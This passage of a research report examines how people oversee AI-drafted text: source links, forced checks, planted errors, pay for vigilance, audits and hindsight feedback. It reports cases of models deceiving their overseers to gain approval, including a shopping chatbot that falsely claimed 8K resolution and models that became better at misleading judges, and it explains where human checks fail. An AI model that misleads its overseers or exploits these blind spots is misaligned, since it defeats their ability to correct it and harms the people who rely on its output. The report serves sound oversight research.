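Overseers who write their own version before opening the AI draft have something to compare it with. This should help most with omissions, because a missing symptom is easier to spot when they have included it in their own note. Moramarco and colleagues had three doctors work in this order, but to measure time rather than error detection. Writing a note took about three and a half minutes on average, and editing a model's draft afterwards took almost two minutes and twenty seconds. A doctor who did both would need nearly six minutes, so the draft would save no time. Writing a short list of key facts instead of a full note would be quicker, but its effect on detection is unknown.

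People don't necessarily stand by what they have written. In Röttger and colleagues' first experiment, the writers had all written their own paragraphs, but they still left 77% of the AI's paragraphs unchanged. Without a comparison group that hadn't written first, the experiment can't show whether they would have edited even less if they had skipped that step.

Another reason to write some texts by hand is to stay good at it. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for the share of cases that people must work through themselves to keep their skill constant:

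h = γ / (φπ + γ)

In the formula, π is the share of cases the AI gets wrong, φ is the rate at which people learn from those failures, and γ is the rate at which unused skill fades. If φ and γ are equal, people must do 67% of cases themselves when the AI fails half the time, 91% when it fails one time in ten, and 99% when it fails one time in a hundred. The formula assumes that people learn only from the AI's failures. If people learned just as much from checking correct drafts, the share they must do themselves would not rise as the AI improved.

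### Source links and marked passages

A link from each statement to its source makes checking quicker, if overseers use it. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports two experiments, each with 90 people, who reviewed a chatbot's claims about data. Some saw only the claims, some also saw code, and some could hover over a claim to see the steps and results behind it. In the experiment that included wrong claims, people seemed to find those claims less accurate when they could hover to see the steps and results.

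Doubting a text doesn't always lead to correcting it. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 researchers used a system that matched each claim in an AI answer with evidence from the source papers. They trusted the answers less than when they had ordinary citations, but edited them in much the same way. Time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface kept them from using the evidence properly.

Links to sources could even make raters catch fewer errors. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people often didn't open the links, and one in which sources made an AI's answers seem more credible. Evidence placed within the text, for example behind a dropdown button, got more attention.

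Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, placed charts beside the sentences they supported in draft reports for patients with chronic diseases. The drafts also stated when data were missing. Three physicians reviewed 24 drafts and estimated that they changed 8.3% of the content on average. Yet they rated the time saved at 4.79 on a ten-point scale where 5 meant no better than writing by hand. The paper doesn't report timing the physicians, so this rating reflects their impression.

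Zhang and colleagues think the physicians felt they had to verify everything because they remained responsible for it. If so, a developer who scored these drafts by edit distance would consider them nearly finished, while one who scored them by editing time would see no time saved over writing from scratch. The physicians raised one minor concern and no safety-critical ones, but the drafts had no planted errors, so we can't tell how much they missed.

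A larger pilot at Stanford tested MedAgentBrief, a tool that drafted summaries of hospital stays overnight and linked each statement to its source note. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) summarises the study, which Grolleau and colleagues published in JAMA Network Open. Doctors used the tool's text in 57% of 384 discharges. In feedback on 100 drafts, they reported omissions in 25, factual mistakes in 20, invented content in two and wrong citations in none.

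*MedAgentBrief development and prospective real-world evaluation of an LLM-based hospital course summarizer* reports that, of the seven doctors with earlier timings for comparison, five became faster, by up to 2.9 minutes per summary, and two became slower, by up to 1.5 minutes. All the drafts had links, so the pilot can't show what the links contributed.

Links can't help with omissions, the most common fault, because there is no statement to link. Many were events that happened after the overnight draft, or laboratory results stored outside the clinical notes. A doctor who adds them makes an ungrounded edit. Giving the model those records would prevent some of the omissions and make the remaining edits safer to train on.

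*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out that the citations in ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM lead to a source but don't show which statements are most likely to be wrong. Marking doubtful passages would show this, but overseers might then neglect the rest. Suppose they normally notice half of all errors, but with marking they notice 90% of errors in marked passages and only 20% elsewhere. Marking then helps only if more than 43% of the errors are in marked passages.

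A developer who rewards a model for low editing effort should have a separate program place the marks. Each mark takes up the overseer's time, so the model would learn to place fewer marks if it placed them itself.

### Forced checks and planted errors

A forced check is a step that overseers can't skip, such as typing the dose from the patient's record before they can sign. In the earlier example of a missing dose, inventing one worked better than leaving a blank because overseers noticed invented doses only 30% of the time. If a forced check exposed every invented dose, inventing one would take overseers the same 40 seconds as a blank, unless the guess was right.

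The best-known test of the idea, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), studied decisions rather than drafts. Its 199 participants had advice from an AI, and some had to decide for themselves first, ask for the advice or wait for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than those who saw it straight away with an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and the designs helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than they helped others.

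A forced check should take the same effort whether or not the overseer finds an error. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study rejected fewer wrong figures when each rejection meant extra work.

An employer can test whether any of these changes work by planting errors in drafts and counting how many the overseer catches. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats the quality of oversight as something to measure, and warns that overseeing a capable system erodes the skills that oversight requires. An employer needs roughly 100 planted errors to estimate an overseer's detection rate to within about ten percentage points. If an overseer signs 50 drafts a day and 2% contain a planted error, they would see one a day, so the estimate would take 100 working days.

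Employers can also use the catch rate for planted errors, together with the log of corrections, to estimate how many natural errors overseers miss. If overseers catch 35% of planted errors and correct 70 natural ones, the drafts probably contained about 200 natural errors, and about 130 of them went uncorrected. The estimate is reliable only if planted errors are as hard to spot as natural ones. Employers also have to remove every planted error before anyone uses the text, and keep these drafts out of the training data.

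### Paying for vigilance

When drafts are usually good, checking them carefully is a poor use of the overseer's time. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes an argument by Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that as an AI's errors become rarer, it costs more to motivate people to look for them. An organisation may then reasonably accept occasional failures, delay adopting the AI or use a less reliable one that keeps people alert. The article also suggests using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look for errors.

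Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version. If the AI is wrong with probability p and the reviewer catches an error with probability q, the final output is correct with probability

1 − p(1 − q)

When the AI's error rate p is small, the final output is almost always correct whatever the reviewer does. Paying a fixed sum for each correct output therefore mostly rewards the AI's work, and the payment needed to sustain a given level of reviewer effort grows in proportion to 1/p. More elaborate schemes based on accuracy can slow this growth, but the payment still rises without limit as p approaches zero. Random spot checks don't solve the problem, because a reviewer who never looks at the outputs will pass nearly all of the checks.

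Their solution is to plant errors in a share ρ of the tasks and pay a bonus b for each one corrected. In their simplest example, catching errors with probability q takes q²/2 in effort. If the reviewer is paid R per correct output, the reviewer's best choice is q = p·R, where p is the share of drafts that already contain errors. With planted errors, it is q = ρ·b. The table shows what it would take to reach a detection rate of 80%, with errors planted in 5% of drafts and a bonus of 16. The units are arbitrary.

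| AI drafts with an error | Payment per correct output | Average bonus per draft with planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 80 | 0.64 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 0.64 |

The bonus doesn't depend on how good the AI is, though preparing planted errors adds to the cost. Yin and colleagues suggest making these errors by altering correct outputs or reusing past AI errors that people corrected. Past errors look natural, but somebody caught every one of them, so a test built only from them would overstate how well overseers find subtle errors.

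Yin and colleagues tested the scheme in simulations with survey and protein data. It cost 70% to 80% less than the alternatives for equally precise estimates. The simulated reviewers knew the rules and responded rationally, but real reviewers may not. In Enke and colleagues' experiment, even a very large bonus did not reduce anchoring, so paying overseers may get them to look longer without helping them see an error that fits the draft.

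### Independent ratings and audits

Someone who will never edit a draft has no typing to save, so their ratings shouldn't favour drafts that are quick to finish. Small and colleagues used such raters to compare edited hospital summaries, and they noticed that the AI-based versions contained more confabulations. Developers could use ratings like these for training as well as evaluation.

Independent raters can still miss errors. The judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment had nothing to edit, yet training models on proxies for approval still made them better at misleading the judges. Independent raters also know less about the case than the doctor who saw the patient. Airbnb's results with adopted replies suggest that they may also check less carefully than someone about to send the text.

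Adding a second reader helps less if both readers tend to miss the same errors. In the earlier example of drafts with one obvious and one subtle error, a second reader would reduce the average number of errors left in each draft only from 1.00 to 0.82.

An audit replaces a quick second reading with a thorough reading of a random sample of approved texts. The sample has to include texts that nobody edited, which were left out of the check for factual errors in the LearnLM tutoring trial. If auditors find no serious errors in 300 texts, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 1%, assuming they would have noticed one.

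Part of an audit can be automated. For *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), clinicians listed the most important facts about a patient, and several language models voted on whether a summary included each one. The paper concludes that the models' votes can replicate expert judgement well enough for continuous monitoring. But this method checks only for omissions, so a summary with every key fact and an invented dose could get full marks. A developer who rewarded this score alone would encourage fuller drafts without penalising invented details.

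Auditing 1% of the log doesn't correct the other 99%. To improve the training data, developers have to act on the patterns the audit finds, for example by excluding a type of draft that often fails. They could also use the audited texts as a separate reward for accuracy. In the closest test of this, Wen and colleagues trained models on known correct answers, which made the models more accurate and less misleading.

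### Feedback after the consequences are known

An overseer approves a draft before anyone has acted on it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the feedback comes later. They trained small Llama models to advise customers on shopping, restaurants and courses. The models could see each option's features, such as a television's resolution, but customers had to ask about them.

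A larger language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, with 10,000 comparisons for training in each setting. In one version, it judged the advice immediately, and in the other, it did so only after learning whether the chosen product met the customer's needs. The chatbot could influence the customer's expectations but not the product itself.

When the chatbot in the shopping task was trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while customers got worse results. In one example, it falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of the televisions did.

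Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots. They scored −1 for buying something unsuitable, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

| | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
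| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people were about equally happy with both chatbots, so their approval didn't distinguish the two. Training on shopping alone with hindsight feedback also improved the average score on a separate hallucination test from 0.44 to 0.50, whereas training with immediate feedback left it at 0.43.

This is the strongest evidence that a change in feedback produces a more truthful model. But the customers didn't edit anything, and the simulation could reveal bad purchases because it contained the true features of every product. To simulate the harm from an invented dose, a developer would need to know the right dose, and could then score accuracy directly. Feedback from real consequences, such as a pharmacist's query or a later correction to the record, doesn't require the developer to know the right dose. But these consequences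 can take weeks to appear, and many errors never cause visible trouble.

### Choosing which drafts to check again

Careful checking is too expensive to do on every draft. *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions* (Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) proposes EDIT, a method for choosing which AI outputs to send to an editor, who may be an expert or a stronger AI. EDIT limits the cost and the share of reviews that turn out to be needless. It is designed to miss as few necessary edits as possible within those limits, but it can't guarantee that misses stay below a set level.

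EDIT estimates the probability η that the editor would change an output, and sends the output for review if

η > α + β·c

where c is the cost of reviewing it. For each batch of outputs, the method raises β just enough to stay within the budget. After the editor has finished, it raises α if too many of the reviewed outputs needed no change, and lowers it if few did. It also updates its estimate of η, using only the outputs that the editor saw.

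In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 answered questions from four benchmarks in 250 batches of ten, and the editor could review up to five answers per batch. Mirrokni and colleagues compared EDIT with asking Llama which answers to review.

| Benchmark | Necessary edits found: EDIT | Necessary edits found: Llama's choice | Reviews that led to an edit: EDIT | Reviews that led to an edit: Llama's choice |
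|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 78% | 62% | 47% | 44% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 70% | 24% | 66% | 47% |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 41% | 22% | 75% | 75% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 64% | 31% | 59% | 45% |

EDIT found more of the errors than Llama did on all four benchmarks, partly because it used more of the budget. Judging from the figures, it sent about twice as many answers for review as Llama did on MMLU-Pro, and 1.2 to 1.9 times as many on the other benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA, it also chose better which answers to send, since a larger share of its reviews led to an edit. On PopQA, the whole gain came from sending more answers for review.

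In an edit-and-approve workflow, an overseer already sees every draft, so EDIT would be most useful for choosing which approved texts get a second, more thorough check. Mirrokni and colleagues did not train a model on the corrections it found. They also counted every wrong answer as needing an edit, which assumes an editor who never misses an error.

If editors missed some errors, EDIT would learn to predict which errors they notice. A draft that certainly contains a subtle error, which editors catch 10% of the time, would get an η of 0.10. A draft with a 20% chance of an obvious error, which they catch 90% of the time, would get 0.18 and be reviewed first. When an editor missed an error, the method would also count the review as needless and send fewer similar drafts in future. Including some randomly chosen drafts, and having someone check them thoroughly against the source, would show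 which errors the method had learned to score too low.
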